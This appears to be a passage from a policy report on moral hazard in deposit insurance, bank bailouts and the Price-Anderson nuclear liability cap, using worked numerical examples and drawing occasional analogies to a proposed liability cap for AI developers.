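In the worked example, an insurer that charged 7.5 for the gamble and nothing for the safe plan would cut the owners' expected gain from gambling to 5, so they would choose the safe plan, which gives them 7. Anginer and colleagues report that critics doubt governments have the information, resources or incentives to match prices to risk this well.

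Politics can also narrow the gap between the premiums that risky and safe banks pay. For about a decade from 1996, most American banks paid no premium because the insurance fund had reached its target size. *FDIC proposes slim resolution plans, lower insurance fees* (Sanneh, 2026) reported that in June 2026 the FDIC again proposed large cuts in premiums, citing the fund's financial health. A cut need not encourage risk if risky banks still pay enough extra. But although a full fund shows that past losses have been manageable, it doesn't show that banks are now safe.

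There is better evidence for supervision. Anginer and colleagues scored countries on their bank supervisors' powers, such as whether they could replace managers or stop dividends, and measured systemic risk, meaning how much one bank's distress worsens the condition of the whole banking system. Where supervisors had strong powers, unlimited deposit guarantees had no detectable effect on systemic risk before the crisis and were associated with lower risk during it. Where supervisors were weak, the guarantees were associated with higher risk in both periods. This evidence is limited because countries with strong supervisors differ in many other ways, and because the score measures supervisors' powers, not how they used them.

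Capital rules address the problem most directly, by making owners risk more of their own money, but they achieve little if the minimum is too low. In the 1910s, American states required their insured banks to hold minimum amounts of capital and cash. Uninsured banks had to satisfy their depositors as well as the regulator, but Calomiris and Jaremski found that insured banks kept their capital close to the minimum, which was often too little to save them when crop prices fell.

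Deposit insurance changed banks' lending, deposits and cash less in Kansas, where joining was voluntary, than in Nebraska and South Dakota, where it was compulsory. Safe banks in Kansas could refuse to subsidise risky ones, and at least 35 per cent of the state's banks stayed out. But the banks most eager to join a voluntary scheme may be the ones most likely to need the money.

### The argument over raising the American limit

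Federal deposit insurance began in 1933 as a temporary measure that paid at most $2,500 per depositor, or about $46,000 in 2016 money, according to the policy brief *Stealing Deposits* (Calomiris and Jaremski, 2017). The limit is now $250,000. A bill introduced in March 2026 would give the FDIC six months to choose a limit of up to $5 million for certain accounts that pay no interest, which small businesses often use for payroll. *Lawmakers introduce revamped bipartisan deposit insurance bill* (Mueller, 2026) reports that an earlier version would have covered $10 million and that large banks opposed it. Community banks, midsize banks and credit unions had praised that version, because customers already assume that the government will rescue the largest banks. A century ago, small rural banks likewise campaigned for state insurance while large city banks fought it.

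Supporters say the moral hazard argument asks too much of depositors. Newsmax's *Raising FDIC Insurance Cap Would Help Smaller Banks Compete* (2026), an opinion piece, argues that retirees and entrepreneurs can't be expected to study bank balance sheets, and that shareholders and managers already have enough reason to be careful because they lose everything when a bank fails. The first point is fair for most households. Depositors in the 1910s did distinguish between safe and risky banks, but a business with several million dollars in one account is better placed to do so than a family with modest savings. The second point depends on how much shareholders and managers have to lose. In the worked example, the owners of the bank with deposits of 95 also lose everything if the gamble fails, but they still take it because they have only 5 of their own money in the bank.

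In *A "Main Street" Bank Bill That Would Really Hurt Main Street*, an opinion piece opposing the bill, Jealous says that banks with less than $10 billion in assets would be exempt for ten years from the added costs of the higher limit. If that is right, these banks would get more cover without paying more, and careful ones would pay no less for the additional cover than reckless ones.

ABA Banking Journal's *Lawmakers introduce deposit insurance reform bills* (2026) describes three related bills that House Republicans introduced at the same time. One would set up emergency guarantees for accounts that pay no interest. The evidence from 2004–2009 makes coverage that begins only in a crisis sound attractive, because it would calm depositors when runs are likely and leave them exposed to losses in the years when banks tend to take on risk. But large depositors who expect the guarantee may stop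 watching their banks long before a crisis.

Banks can also get around the limit through reciprocal deposit arrangements, in which they exchange portions of a large deposit so that each portion falls under the limit at a different bank. A depositor whose money is split this way is fully insured and has little reason to ask how any of the banks is run, even though the official limit hasn't changed. A housing package passed in the summer of 2026 gave smaller banks more room to use these arrangements to compete for large corporate and municipal depositors, as *Community banks notch rare victory in housing package* (Williams, 2026) explained before the package became law.

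A group of community banks also plans to offer private insurance for deposits above $250,000. Wack (2026), in *Private-sector deposit insurance is reemerging. Can it work?*, notes that sceptics point to the spotty history of such schemes. A private insurer could refuse risky banks or charge them more, which would restore some of the discipline that large depositors stop imposing once they are insured. But if member banks fund the scheme, it may have the same problem as the state funds of the 1920s, which the strongest banks left just as the losses arrived.

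## Bank bailouts and state guarantees

Bondholders and other banks also lend to banks, usually without insurance, and governments have often protected them. A state guarantee is a legal duty to pay a bank's debts if the bank can't. A bailout is a rescue with public money, which a government may decide on during a crisis without having promised it. Lenders try to guess which banks the government would save, and the banks they expect it to save can borrow cheaply even without a written guarantee. Talk of a backstop for AI companies raises the same issue, because expecting a rescue can change behaviour long before anyone needs one.

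### How an expected rescue changes a bank's choices

In the earlier example of a bank with debts of 95, the owners can gamble on ending with assets of 120 or 80. Uninsured lenders who know about this option demand a repayment of 110 if the gamble succeeds, so the owners prefer the safe plan, which is worth 7 to them.

Now suppose the lenders think that if the bank fails, there is a 50 per cent chance that the government will pay them in full. They will accept 100 instead of 110. On average, the gamble then gives the owners 10 and costs taxpayers 5, so the owners take it. The owners would still prefer the gamble if lenders put the chance of a rescue at anything above about 15 per cent.

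The lenders also have less reason to watch the bank. If they missed the gamble and asked for only 95, they would lose 7.5 on average if no rescue were possible and 3.75 if there were a 50% chance of one. Studying the bank's accounts is therefore worth half as much to them.

This effect is hard to measure in real banks, because risky banks would need more rescues even if nobody expected one. Dam and Koetter (2012), in *Bank Bailouts and Moral Hazard*, looked for something that changes a bank's chance of rescue without otherwise changing its risk. They argue that regional politics does this in Germany, and they used it to estimate how expected rescues affected banks there between 1995 and 2006. Raising those expectations by two standard deviations, roughly the gap between a bank with poor prospects of rescue and one with good prospects, increased the probability of official distress from 6.6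 to 9.4 per cent.

The estimate depends on the assumption that local politics affects bank distress only through expected rescues. Local politicians often sit on the supervisory boards of German savings banks, so they could push a bank to lend to struggling local firms as well as help rescue it later. If they did push such lending, it would cause some of the added distress, and the estimate would overstate the effect of expected rescues.

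### When protection makes owners more careful

A guarantee can let a bank borrow more cheaply and earn more, which raises what Keeley described as its charter value, the value its owners would lose if it closed. Levy Yeyati and Cordella (1999), in *Bank Bailouts*, showed that a central bank can reduce risk on balance by committing in advance to rescue banks only in certain circumstances, such as a severe recession.

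Suppose the bank in the example has insured deposits of 95 and a charter worth 12, but a recession has a one-in-four chance of soon closing it whatever its owners do. The charter is then worth only 9 to them. Counting the charter, the safe plan gives them 16 and the gamble gives them 17, so they gamble. If the government promises to save banks that fail because of a recession, the charter is worth 12 again, so the owners choose the safe plan.

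The promise works only if it excludes banks that fail because of their own gambles. If the government also saved those banks and let the owners keep the charter, the gamble would be worth 24.5 to the owners and the safe plan only 19. In practice, a recession exposes bad loans, so it's hard to tell a careful but unlucky bank from a reckless one.

Dell'Ariccia and Ratnovski (2014) argue in *Bailouts and Systemic Insurance* that a bank has less reason to be prudent if contagion, where one bank's failure brings down others, may ruin it anyway. Protecting it from contagion can therefore give it more reason to be prudent, especially when contagion is likely and the owners of a rescued bank gain little from the rescue.

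How guarantees affect a bank's caution also depends on whether the bank can respond by putting in less of its own money. In a model by Cordella, Dell'Ariccia and Marquez, guarantees always increase borrowing and risk when banks choose their own capital. When a regulator sets the capital, guarantees can either increase or reduce risk, depending on how much borrowing the regulator allows, how profitable lending is and how much the interests of the people running the bank differ from those of its lenders.

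A guarantee is most likely to make a bank careful if it covers only misfortunes outside the bank's control, the bank has valuable future business, and a regulator stops it from running down its capital. Moral hazard is more likely to outweigh this effect when a rescue would cover the bank's own mistakes and its lenders would otherwise have monitored it closely. If the lenders weren't monitoring it anyway, a guarantee removes little discipline.

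### The end of the German savings banks' guarantee

Germany's main savings bank association had 452 member banks, with more than €1 trillion in combined assets. Local governments owned the banks, and each bank served its own area, mainly by taking deposits and lending to households and small firms. The governments had to keep the banks solvent and to pay their creditors if the banks could not. Private banks complained that this gave the savings banks an unfair advantage.

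On 17 July 2001, Germany and the European Commission agreed to end the guarantee. *The Impact of Public Guarantees on Bank Risk Taking* (Gropp, Gruendl and Guettler, 2012; published in the Review of Finance in 2014) describes the change as a court decision. A European Commission press release, *EU Agree Plan Ending State Aid to Public Banks* (2002), describes it as a settlement under the rules on state aid. On either account, the guarantee ended because of a dispute about competition, not because the savings banks had become safer or more dangerous.

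The end of state guarantees for German savings banks is better evidence than a simple comparison of banks with and without guarantees, because governments usually introduce guarantees during a crisis, when banks' loans are going bad anyway. Germany had no major banking crisis between 1996 and 2006. The savings banks were also fairly small, so their lenders had little reason to expect the government to rescue them as "too big to fail" once the written guarantee ended.

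Gropp and colleagues reasoned that if moral hazard had been the stronger effect, the banks should become more careful without the guarantee, and if charter value had been stronger, they should become less careful. They had the annual accounts of 87,702 business customers and gave each a credit score based on its working capital, retained earnings, profit, net worth and sales. A higher score meant a safer borrower. After 2001:

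- the average borrower's score rose by 7.7 per cent;
- the average loan shrank by 17.5 per cent;
- interest rates rose by 0.88 percentage points relative to German government bonds, even though the remaining borrowers were safer.

The banks dropped some risky customers, but the larger change was in which new borrowers they accepted. Credit scores rose by 0.49 among new borrowers and by 0.13 among existing ones. The higher interest rates suggest that the banks had charged too little for risk while the guarantee was in place. The size of the interest rate increase is uncertain, because an earlier version of the paper (Gropp and colleagues, 2010) put it at 0.46 points. The estimates for credit scores and loan size barely changed between versions.

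These figures could reflect something that happened to all German banks after 2001. Gropp and colleagues therefore compared the savings banks with 877 other German banks that had never had the guarantee. They lacked data on those banks' borrowers, so they used the banks' own z-scores, which are higher for safer banks.

| | Savings banks, 1995–2000 | Savings banks, 2001–2006 | Other banks, 1995–2000 | Other banks, 2001–2006 |
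|---|---|---|---|---|
| Z-score (logarithm) | 3.18 | 3.68 | 4.26 | 3.62 |
| Variation in return on assets | 0.23% | 0.16% | 0.14% | 0.29% |
| Capital as a share of assets | 4.3% | 5.2% | 5.7% | 6.4% |

The typical savings bank's z-score rose by about two-thirds, while the typical score at other banks fell by nearly half. The savings banks had started out riskier and ended up about as safe as the other banks.

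More than half of the difference comes from the other banks getting worse. Germany had a recession in 2002 and 2003, which may have hurt these banks more than the savings banks for reasons unrelated to the guarantee. The largest of the other banks had more than €500 billion in assets, whereas no savings bank had more than €30 billion. Gropp and colleagues matched each savings bank with the four most similar banks and still found that the savings banks had become relatively safer. But matching cannot rule out that borrowers turned away by savings banks went to the comparison banks and made them riskier. In that case, some of the risk moved between banks, and risk across the whole banking system fell less than the comparison suggests.

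There is some evidence that lenders' vigilance mattered. Savings banks came to rely more on deposits, which were still insured, and less on debt whose price responds to risk. Around the announcement, the extra interest that investors required on savings banks' bonds rose from 0.45 to 0.51 percentage points, while it hardly changed for other banks. This rise is puzzling because the agreement left existing bonds fully guaranteed. Investors may have doubted that the owners would honour the old guarantee promptly, or expected the bonds to become harder to sell.

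The savings banks' mutual support fund announced in December 2003 that it would charge riskier members more. But the banks' borrowers had already become safer in 2001–2003, so the new charges can't explain the whole change. Borrowers became safer still in 2004–2006. The risk-based charges may have helped, or some banks may have been slow to adjust to losing the guarantee.

Körner and Schnabel (2013), in *Abolishing Public Guarantees in the Absence of Market Discipline*, studied the same reform and concluded that savings banks took more risk after losing their guarantees. They found that borrowing became more expensive for these banks because the Landesbanken, the larger regional banks they partly owned, had also lost their guarantee and passed on their higher costs, not because lenders were watching the savings banks more closely. This made the savings banks' charters less valuable. Gropp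 and colleagues' data on individual borrowers are strong evidence that lending standards rose, but because the studies disagree, it is risky to rely on savings banks alone as proof that guarantees encourage recklessness.

### What the Landesbanken did with four years' notice

The agreement included a long transition period, which let banks keep issuing guaranteed debt until July 2005 if it matured by the end of 2015. Savings banks funded themselves mostly with deposits and lent locally, but the Landesbanken borrowed heavily from investors and did business internationally, so they could make much more use of the transition period.

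*Government Guarantees and Bank Risk Taking Incentives* (Fischer, Hainz and colleagues, 2014) examined 1,578 large corporate loans from 1997 to 2008. Before July 2001, the Landesbanken had borrowers about as risky as other banks' and charged them similar interest. Afterwards, their borrowers were clearly riskier than other banks', yet they charged 0.27 to 0.66 percentage points less. The Landesbanken also kept a larger share of the loans on their own books, so they weren't just passing the risk to other lenders.

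Fischer and colleagues explain this through timing. The banks knew at once that they would lose their cheap borrowing, which made their future business less valuable. But their lenders had no new reason for concern until the guaranteed borrowing ended. For four years, then, the owners had less to lose and the banks could still borrow as if they were safe.

Four Landesbanken faced credit rating cuts of four to six grades. After 2001, they lent to riskier firms than Landesbanken facing smaller cuts did. They also borrowed more while they could. Bayern LB issued 14 times as much public debt in the four-year transition as in the two years before it, and Sachsen LB almost 16 times as much. By the end of 2006, Sachsen LB's exposure to investment vehicles that bought long-term securities with short-term loans was €25 billion, equal to 37 per cent of its assets. Governments began rescuing Landesbanken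 in 2007.

Only eight Landesbanken appear in the loan data, and some had been active in these investments before 2001, so the reform cannot explain all their losses. Still, the pattern is a reason to end a guarantee quickly, or at least to restrict new guaranteed debt until it ends. A developer that expected to lose a liability cap in four years might similarly hurry to release models while the cap still applied. The comparison holds only if the cap would also cover harm those models caused after it ended, as the German guarantee covered old bonds after 2005.

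### Safer ratios and riskier loans in the United States

During the 2008 financial crisis, the US government bought shares in banks through the Troubled Asset Relief Program (TARP) to give them more capital. The program supported more than 700 firms. In *Safer ratios, riskier portfolios*, Duchin and Sosyura (2014) used the banks' applications to study what the banks did with the help.

"Safer Ratios, Riskier Portfolios" compared banks that the government approved for bailout funds with banks that it turned down. It used data on individual mortgages and corporate loans to account for differences in borrowers' demand for credit and their creditworthiness. After the rescue, approved banks made riskier loans and bought riskier securities, but their official capital ratios improved.

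A bailout can raise a bank's capital ratio and still leave it with less capital after a bad year, because the ratio groups assets into broad classes. Suppose a bank has mortgages of 100 and capital of 8, and would lose 4 in a bad year. The government adds 3 of capital, which raises the reported ratio from 8 to 11 per cent. The bank then replaces its mortgages with riskier ones that would lose 10 in a bad year. If the rule treats all these mortgages alike, the reported ratio stays at 11 per cent, but a bad year would now leave the bank with capital of 1, compared with 4 before the rescue.

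Banks took more risk by switching to riskier borrowers within the same class, which brought in more interest without alarming the regulator. Lending more to everyone would have been the easiest way to take more risk, but it would have lowered their capital ratios. By switching borrowers instead, every bank could truthfully report that it had met the capital rule. An AI developer could similarly pass every required safety test while adding capabilities that the tests don't cover, and a regulator who looked only at the results would think the models were getting safer.

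Duchin and Sosyura's slides on *Safer Ratios, Riskier Portfolios* report that the aided banks' beta, which measures how strongly a share moves with the stock market, rose from 0.80 in 2008 to 1.01 in 2009. It rose even though the banks had less debt relative to their capital, which would normally make their shares steadier. But many bank shares were volatile in those years, so the comparison with rejected applicants is better evidence than the change in beta alone. Banks with weaker boards, for example boards with less expertise, increased their risk more.

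The comparison is limited because the government did not choose banks at random. Rejected banks may have been in worse condition and had to cut their risks to survive, which would make the approved banks look bolder than they were. A later study by Del Viva and colleagues, described in Esade's *Risky business*, covers 1980 to 2014 and also finds that bailouts encouraged rescued institutions to take risks. It measures how closely bank shares resemble lottery tickets, which offer a small chance of a very large gain.

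### Silicon Valley Bank and the promise not to rescue

Silicon Valley Bank served technology start-ups and their investors, and more than 90 per cent of its deposits were above the federal insurance limit. It had put much of this money into long-term bonds, which lost value when interest rates rose in 2022. On 9 March 2023, after the bank announced a loss on selling some of these bonds, customers withdrew $42 billion in a single day. Regulators closed the bank the next morning. Two days later, the US government announced that depositors at both Silicon Valley Bank and Signature Bank in New York would get all their money back, including amounts above the limit.

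When Silicon Valley Bank failed, the authorities did not protect its shareholders or some of its bondholders, and its senior managers lost their jobs. The deposit insurance fund paid at first, and the authorities then charged other banks, mostly large ones, to cover the cost. This charge was an insurance premium collected after the loss, but the banks that paid it had had little chance to stop Silicon Valley Bank from taking the risk.

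The rescue didn't cause the bank's earlier mistakes, unless its customers had been counting on it. Those customers stood to lose their uninsured money, and the bank's published accounts had shown the risk for months, yet most of them paid no attention until the last few days. This suggests that exposing depositors to losses is a poor way to make a bank careful, and that protecting them weakened discipline less than the theory implies. But other large depositors have now seen the government protect deposits above its own insurance limit, and the effect of this will be hard to separate from everything else that has changed in banking since 2023.

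Making owners lose their stake won't stop them from gambling if they have little of their own money in the bank. Managers may care a great deal about their jobs and bonuses, but the threat of losing them does little to restrain them at a bank already close to failure.

Since 2008, governments have therefore tried to make some lenders bear losses. Under a bail-in, the authorities cancel a failing bank's bonds or turn them into shares before they use public money. Suppose that bondholders have lent 20 of the bank's 95 and insured depositors the other 75. If the gamble fails, the bondholders get back only 5, so they will demand 35 if it succeeds. The bank then owes 110 after a successful gamble, as it would if all its lenders were uninsured, so its owners choose the safe plan. A fairly small group of uninsured lenders can deter the bank from gambling, provided they know what it is doing and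 think the chance of a rescue is below 15 per cent.

It's hard to convince lenders that they will bear losses, because the government's interests change in a crisis. Beforehand, it wants lenders to expect losses, but when a bank is about to fail, the government may find that paying them costs less than letting the panic spread. Under the German agreement of 2001, savings banks and Landesbanken had to be able to go bankrupt, and their owners had no duty to fund them. Rating agencies found this credible enough to cut the Landesbanken's ratings, although they judged the banks themselves to be no weaker. A few years later, governments rescued several Landesbanken anyway and guaranteed many of their new bonds.

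European bail-in rules have a similarly uneven record. In June 2017, shareholders and junior bondholders of the Spanish bank Banco Popular lost everything, and a competitor bought the bank for one euro. Later that month, Italy spent billions of euros winding up two banks in the Veneto region and protected their senior bondholders. When Credit Suisse nearly collapsed in March 2023, the Swiss authorities set aside the bail-in plan they had prepared and arranged a takeover with public support. They cancelled about 16 billion francs of the bank's riskiest bonds, but shareholders, who normally lose their money before bondholders do, received about 3 billion.

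## The Price-Anderson Act and nuclear operators' care

The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 limits what American nuclear operators must pay the public after an accident. Unlike most rescued banks, the operators had this protection in writing before they built most of their plants. The Act is probably the closest precedent for a liability cap on AI developers, because a reactor accident would mostly hurt the plant's neighbours, who can't charge a badly run operator more interest, as lenders can with a bank.

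### From government cover to a shared bill

In 1954 Congress let private companies own and run reactors. The companies hesitated because an accident, though unlikely, could lead to claims far beyond any insurance they could buy. Industry witnesses, including one from General Electric, told Congress that firms would probably stay out unless it limited their liability. In *SECY-21-0072*, Hanson (2021), as chairman of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), approved a draft report to Congress that describes what followed. The 1957 Act was meant to make sure there was money for victims and to remove the threat of enormous claims. Operators bought $60 million of insurance, the most then available, and the government promised to pay the next $500 million. The industry owed victims nothing beyond that total of $560 million, or about $5 billion in 2019 dollars.

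Congress expected the Act to last ten years, while the industry was young, but has renewed it repeatedly and made the industry take over the government's share. From 1965, each extra dollar of private insurance reduced the amount the government promised to cover by a dollar. In 1975 Congress added retrospective premiums. If claims exceed the private insurance, every owner of a large reactor pays part of the excess, up to a fixed sum per reactor, which was initially $5 million. When the NRC licensed the 80th large reactor in November 1982, their owners could together owe up to $400 million. With $160 million of private insurance, that reached the $560 million limit, so the government no longer had to cover large reactors.

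| | Private insurance | Highest charge per reactor | Government's share | Limit on liability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1957 | $60 million | None | $500 million | $560 million |
| 1982 | $160 million | $5 million | None | $560 million |
| After the 1988 renewal | $200 million | $63 million | None | About $7 billion |
| After the 2005 renewal | $300 million | $95.8 million | None | About $10 billion |
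| 2025 | $500 million | $158 million, plus 5% | None | Over $16 billion |

Below the limit, victims have an easier case than in most lawsuits. Since 1966, victims of an accident that the NRC classes as extraordinary have had to prove their injury or loss, its value and its link to the radioactive material, but not that anybody was at fault. The operator's cover also protects the companies that designed, built or supplied the plant, so victims need to pursue only one company, but a careless supplier has little to fear from their claims.

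According to the NRC's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief*, as of July 2025 an operator must buy $500 million of insurance for each site. If an accident costs more, the owners of 95 reactors owe up to about $158 million per reactor, or about $15 billion in total. If a court decides that claims may exceed that, the owners owe up to 5 per cent more, which takes the limit, including the insurance, to just over $16 billion. The charge is the same for every reactor of at least 100 megawatts, including the one that had the accident (Congressional Research Service, 2025).

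Congress has promised to consider further help if the money runs out, which might happen after a severe accident. For the 2021 report, the NRC collected operators' estimates of what the most severe accident would cost people outside the plant. The estimates ranged from $6.05 billion to $56.8 billion. The 2011 Fukushima accident in Japan did more than $200 billion of damage. Earth Track, a critic of energy subsidies, points out that operators would pay their charges over about six years, which makes the fund worth less than its nominal total, and that the fund shrinks as reactors close.

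When Congress renewed the Act in 1988, it raised the maximum charge from $5 million to $63 million per reactor. The NRC later advised Congress to renew the Act for only ten years, mainly because companies were starting to build new kinds of reactor, according to Morgan Lewis' *NRC Concludes No Major Congressional Changes Necessary to Price-Anderson Act* (2021). In 2024 Congress extended it to the end of 2065. The charges will still rise with inflation, but for forty years Congress will face no renewal deadline that would make it consider whether they are high enough.

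### One precaution under the cap

Suppose a reactor has a 1-in-100,000 chance each year of an accident that does $100 billion of damage outside the plant and destroys the plant itself, which is worth $10 billion. A precaution costing $200,000 a year would halve that chance. It would prevent one accident every 200,000 years on average, saving the public $100 billion divided by 200,000, or $500,000 a year, so it is clearly worth its cost.

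The operator's own saving is much smaller, too small for it to take the precaution. Avoiding the loss of its plant is worth $50,000 a year. Its share of the liability is about $0.66 billion ($500 million of insurance plus the $158 million charge), and avoiding that is worth $3,300 a year. Even the $3,300 is generous, because the insurers would pay most of the liability, and the operator gains from their saving only if its premium falls.

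| What the operator would lose in an accident | Amount at stake | Yearly saving from the precaution | Would it pay $200,000? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Its plant and the full cost of the damage outside | $110 billion | $550,000 | Yes |
| Everything it owns, with no cap on liability | $20 billion | $100,000 | No |
| Its plant and its share under the cap | $10.66 billion | $53,300 | No |

Abolishing the cap would not change this decision if the operator's total assets, including the plant, were worth $20 billion. The operator can't lose more than it has, so the precaution would save it at most $100,000. It would pay for the precaution voluntarily only if it had at least $40 billion at stake.

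The cap cuts the operator's incentive by nearly half, but it changes the decision only for precautions that cost between $53,300 and $100,000 a year. An operator of this size would refuse more expensive precautions even without a cap, because it couldn't pay for most of the harm anyway. The cap would lead a much richer owner to refuse many more worthwhile precautions.

Victims may also receive more money with the cap. If the operator lost a $10 billion plant, it would have $10 billion left to pay them, whereas the Act provides about $16 billion. Most of that comes from other reactor owners, so the Act can give victims more while costing the operator less.

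The precaution considered so far prevents only the worst accident, but many precautions also prevent accidents that wreck the reactor without releasing much radiation. If such an accident has a 1-in-10,000 chance each year and the precaution halves that too, the operator saves a further $500,000 a year and would buy the precaution without any prompting. The cap matters most for measures that protect the neighbours but not the plant, such as a stronger containment building or a site further from a city. If one of these halved the chance of the $100 billion loss but left the plant just as likely to be destroyed, the operator would save at most $3,300 a year.

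An AI developer may be in this second position more often than a nuclear operator, because a model still works after it helps someone attack a hospital.

### Estimates of the subsidy

A liability cap saves operators money because they don't have to insure against losses above it. Economists' estimates of this saving for the period after 1988 differ almost fortyfold.

Dubin and Rothwell (1990), in *Subsidy to Nuclear Power Through Price-Anderson Liability Limit*, estimated that the cap on liability gave each reactor a subsidy worth $60 million a year before 1982 and $22 million a year after Congress raised the cap in 1988. They used insurers' premiums for the first $160 million of cover and the NRC's estimate of how likely the worst accident was to fit a curve for the probability of losses of every size. They then calculated the subsidy from the part of the curve above the cap.

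Heyes and Liston-Heyes (1998) commented on that paper in *Subsidy to Nuclear Power Through Price-Anderson Liability Limit*. They found that Dubin and Rothwell had misread the insurance contracts and overstated the subsidy by a factor of four to ten, which would reduce the later figure to between $2.2 million and $5.5 million.

The Congressional Budget Office's *Results and Implications of the Analysis*, from 2008, put the subsidy at only about $600,000 per reactor each year. It used engineers' estimates of how often accidents would happen and how much damage they would do, rather than insurance prices. Removing the subsidy, it concluded, would probably raise the cost of nuclear electricity by no more than 1 per cent, even if the expected cost were ten times its estimate. The paper doesn't show where most of the $600,000 comes from. It describes a $500 billion accident that happens three times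 in 100 million years, which would cost an average of only $15,000 a year.

Much of the disagreement is about how likely a catastrophe is. In the illustration, the cap leaves about $84 billion of damage uncovered, so the subsidy is worth $840,000 a year. If the accident were ten times as likely, the subsidy would be worth $8.4 million a year. Insurers and engineers have disagreed by more than a factor of ten. In an earlier paper, *Preparing for the Improbable*, Dubin and Rothwell (1987) calculated that insurance premiums implied a chance of a serious accident at least thirty times higher than the NRC's estimate for an average plant. Either the insurers thought reactors were far more dangerous than the regulator did, or their cover was very expensive to administer, or both.

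In a 2002 article for the Cato Institute, Anthony Heyes later rejected both estimates based on premiums, including his own. He explained that the method assumes insurers know the true odds of an accident and price their policies accordingly, when in fact they don't know those odds. The article's figures in cents per kilowatt-hour are also far too high to match its figures in dollars per reactor, so the per-kilowatt-hour figures may be wrong.

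Writers also disagree about what to compare the cap with. Atomic Insights' *Quantifying the Price-Anderson "subsidy"*, a post on a pro-nuclear blog, quotes Rothwell's later conclusion that the Act has involved no direct subsidy. According to the post, companies without the Act would buy what insurance they could and go bankrupt if claims exceeded their assets. This is a fair description, but bankruptcy would cost an operator more than the Act does. In the illustration, the operator with no cap loses a further $10 billion after losing its plant, while with the cap it owes $158 million plus the surcharge. Heyes is right that the industry would be unlikely to lobby so hard to renew the Act if it were worthless.

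He also suggests that a trivial subsidy probably has a trivial effect on behaviour. This does not follow for safety. In the illustration, the subsidy is less than $1 million a year, which is small for a plant worth $10 billion, but the operator still turns down a precaution that would save the public two and a half times its cost.

### Whether the cap made plants less safe

The courts have considered this question. An environmental group, a trade union and people who lived near two plants that Duke Power was building in North and South Carolina argued that the Act's liability cap was unconstitutional. A federal district court agreed in 1977, partly because it thought the cap encouraged operators to be irresponsible about safety. The Supreme Court reversed in *Duke Power Co. v. Carolina Environmental Study Group* (1978). It reasoned that the cap did not weaken the licensing process and that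 a utility would probably suffer the largest losses from an accident at its own plant.

To bring the case, the residents had to show that the cap affected them, and the Supreme Court accepted the lower court's finding that Duke Power would probably not have completed the plants without it. The justices doubted that the cap reduced care but accepted that it led companies to build more plants, as Congress had intended. However, Legal Planet's *Risk Subsidies and the Future of Nuclear Power in the U.S* (2016), a post otherwise very critical of the Act, acknowledges that American companies had built few new plants in the preceding decades despite the cap and other subsidies.

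No study appears to have isolated the liability cap's effect on safety. Heyes wrote in 2002 that there was little or no hard evidence, and the obstacles he faced remain. All the large commercial reactors in the United States have operated under the Act, so researchers can't compare them with uncapped plants, as they can compare insured and uninsured banks from the 1910s. Serious accidents are too rare to use as a measure of safety. Congress changed the cap for all operators at once, often while regulation was also changing.

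Canada had a similar cap, and opponents including the City of Toronto challenged it in court in the 1990s. Ralph Winter, an economist at the University of Toronto, testified that the cap made an accident more likely, but said he couldn't tell whether the effect was 13 per cent or 35 per cent and didn't believe anyone could. He also cited an internal memo from Ontario Hydro, which he took to show that the utility had some freedom over safety decisions and looked for cheaper alternatives. Looking for cheaper alternatives isn't necessarily reckless, but the memo suggests that licensing leaves some choices to the operator.

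American regulators gave operators similar discretion after the accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania in March 1979, when a reactor's core partly melted. The NRC ordered operators to install new safety systems, including a computer display of key readings, but set no common deadline. Dubin and Rothwell found that plants with more equipment failures and operating errors installed the display sooner. They took this as a sign that owners respond to risk, but it could equally mean that inspectors put more pressure on those plants.

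Three Mile Island supports the Supreme Court's argument about the utility's own losses. Insurers paid about $71 million in claims and legal costs, while the clean-up cost about $973 million and took about 12 years. The owner, General Public Utilities, also had to arrange $412 million of credit to help buy replacement electricity. State regulators would not let it earn anything on the undamaged reactor next door until that reactor restarted in October 1985. Losses this large give an operator a strong reason to prevent a meltdown, regardless of what it would owe the neighbours.

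Very little radiation escaped at Three Mile Island, but at Fukushima the damage outside the plant was many times what the plant was worth. An operator's own losses are therefore a poor guide to how careful it should be about the worst accidents, which are the ones the liability cap covers.

An operator may also pass some of its own losses on to insurers and customers. The NRC requires at least $1.06 billion of insurance per site to pay for stabilising and cleaning up a damaged reactor. State regulators decide how much of an accident's cost a utility can add to customers' bills, and Dubin and Rothwell note that the more it can add, the less reason it has to avoid accidents. General Public Utilities recovered the cost of replacement power but not the interest on the money it had borrowed to buy it. A generous regulator could have weakened the company's incentive to avoid accidents without any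 change to the Price-Anderson Act.

### The argument over equal charges

The private insurers that provide the first layer of coverage charge different plants different prices, which gives operators some financial reason to consider the hazards of their own plants. Legal Planet goes too far when it argues that they have none because they share the risk equally under the cap. When Dubin and Rothwell described the system in 1987, premiums depended on a reactor's size, the number of people nearby and the value of their property. Once a plant had operated for two years, the insurers also scored it on factors such as radiation exposure, regulatory record and the soundness of its containment. A good score could cut the premium by up to 20 per cent, and a bad one could raise it by up to 30 per cent.

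That can matter more than the size of the expected claims suggests. The average premium for a site with one reactor was about $1.1 million in 2025. If the same percentages still applied, the best score would save such a site about $220,000 a year, slightly more than the precaution in the illustration costs. The insurers could then persuade an operator to take a precaution it would otherwise refuse. However, utilities can usually pass their premiums on to customers, which would remove much of the benefit.

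The criticism of equal charges applies better to the second layer, which now provides more than nine-tenths of the money. Dubin and Rothwell used a mathematical model to test what would happen if safer plants paid less after an accident. They assumed that each reactor had a 0.03 per cent chance of an accident each year and that a new safety system would cut that chance by a tenth. The system cost $17 million at first but became cheaper as other utilities installed it, so each owner had a reason to wait. They calculated how many years an average owner would wait.

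| Highest retrospective charge | Same charge for everyone | 10% discount for installing the system | 30% discount |
|---|---|---|---|
| $5 million | 3.81 years | 3.75 years | 3.64 years |
| $65 million | 3.58 years | 2.88 years | 1.65 years |
| $105 million | 3.43 years | 2.35 years | 0.54 years |

Raising an equal charge from $5 million to $105 million shortens the wait by less than five months. A 30 per cent discount on a charge of $65 million shortens it by almost two years. Of the charges in the table, $65 million is the closest to today's after adjusting for inflation.

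The discount works so much better because an operator is far more likely to pay for another operator's accident than for its own. With 100 reactors, there is about a 3 per cent chance each year that one of them has an accident and every operator is charged. Installing the system lowers an owner's own chance of an accident by 0.003 percentage points, which on a charge of $65 million saves it about $2,000 a year on average. A 30 per cent discount applies whichever reactor has the accident, so it saves the owner nearly $600,000 a year on average.

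These results come from a simulation and depend on its assumed costs and probabilities. Critics at the time doubted that engineers and financial analysts could make such precise calculations about safety. Dubin and Rothwell replied that executives could behave as though they had made them. That is harder to believe for a charge no operator has ever paid than for a yearly insurance bill.

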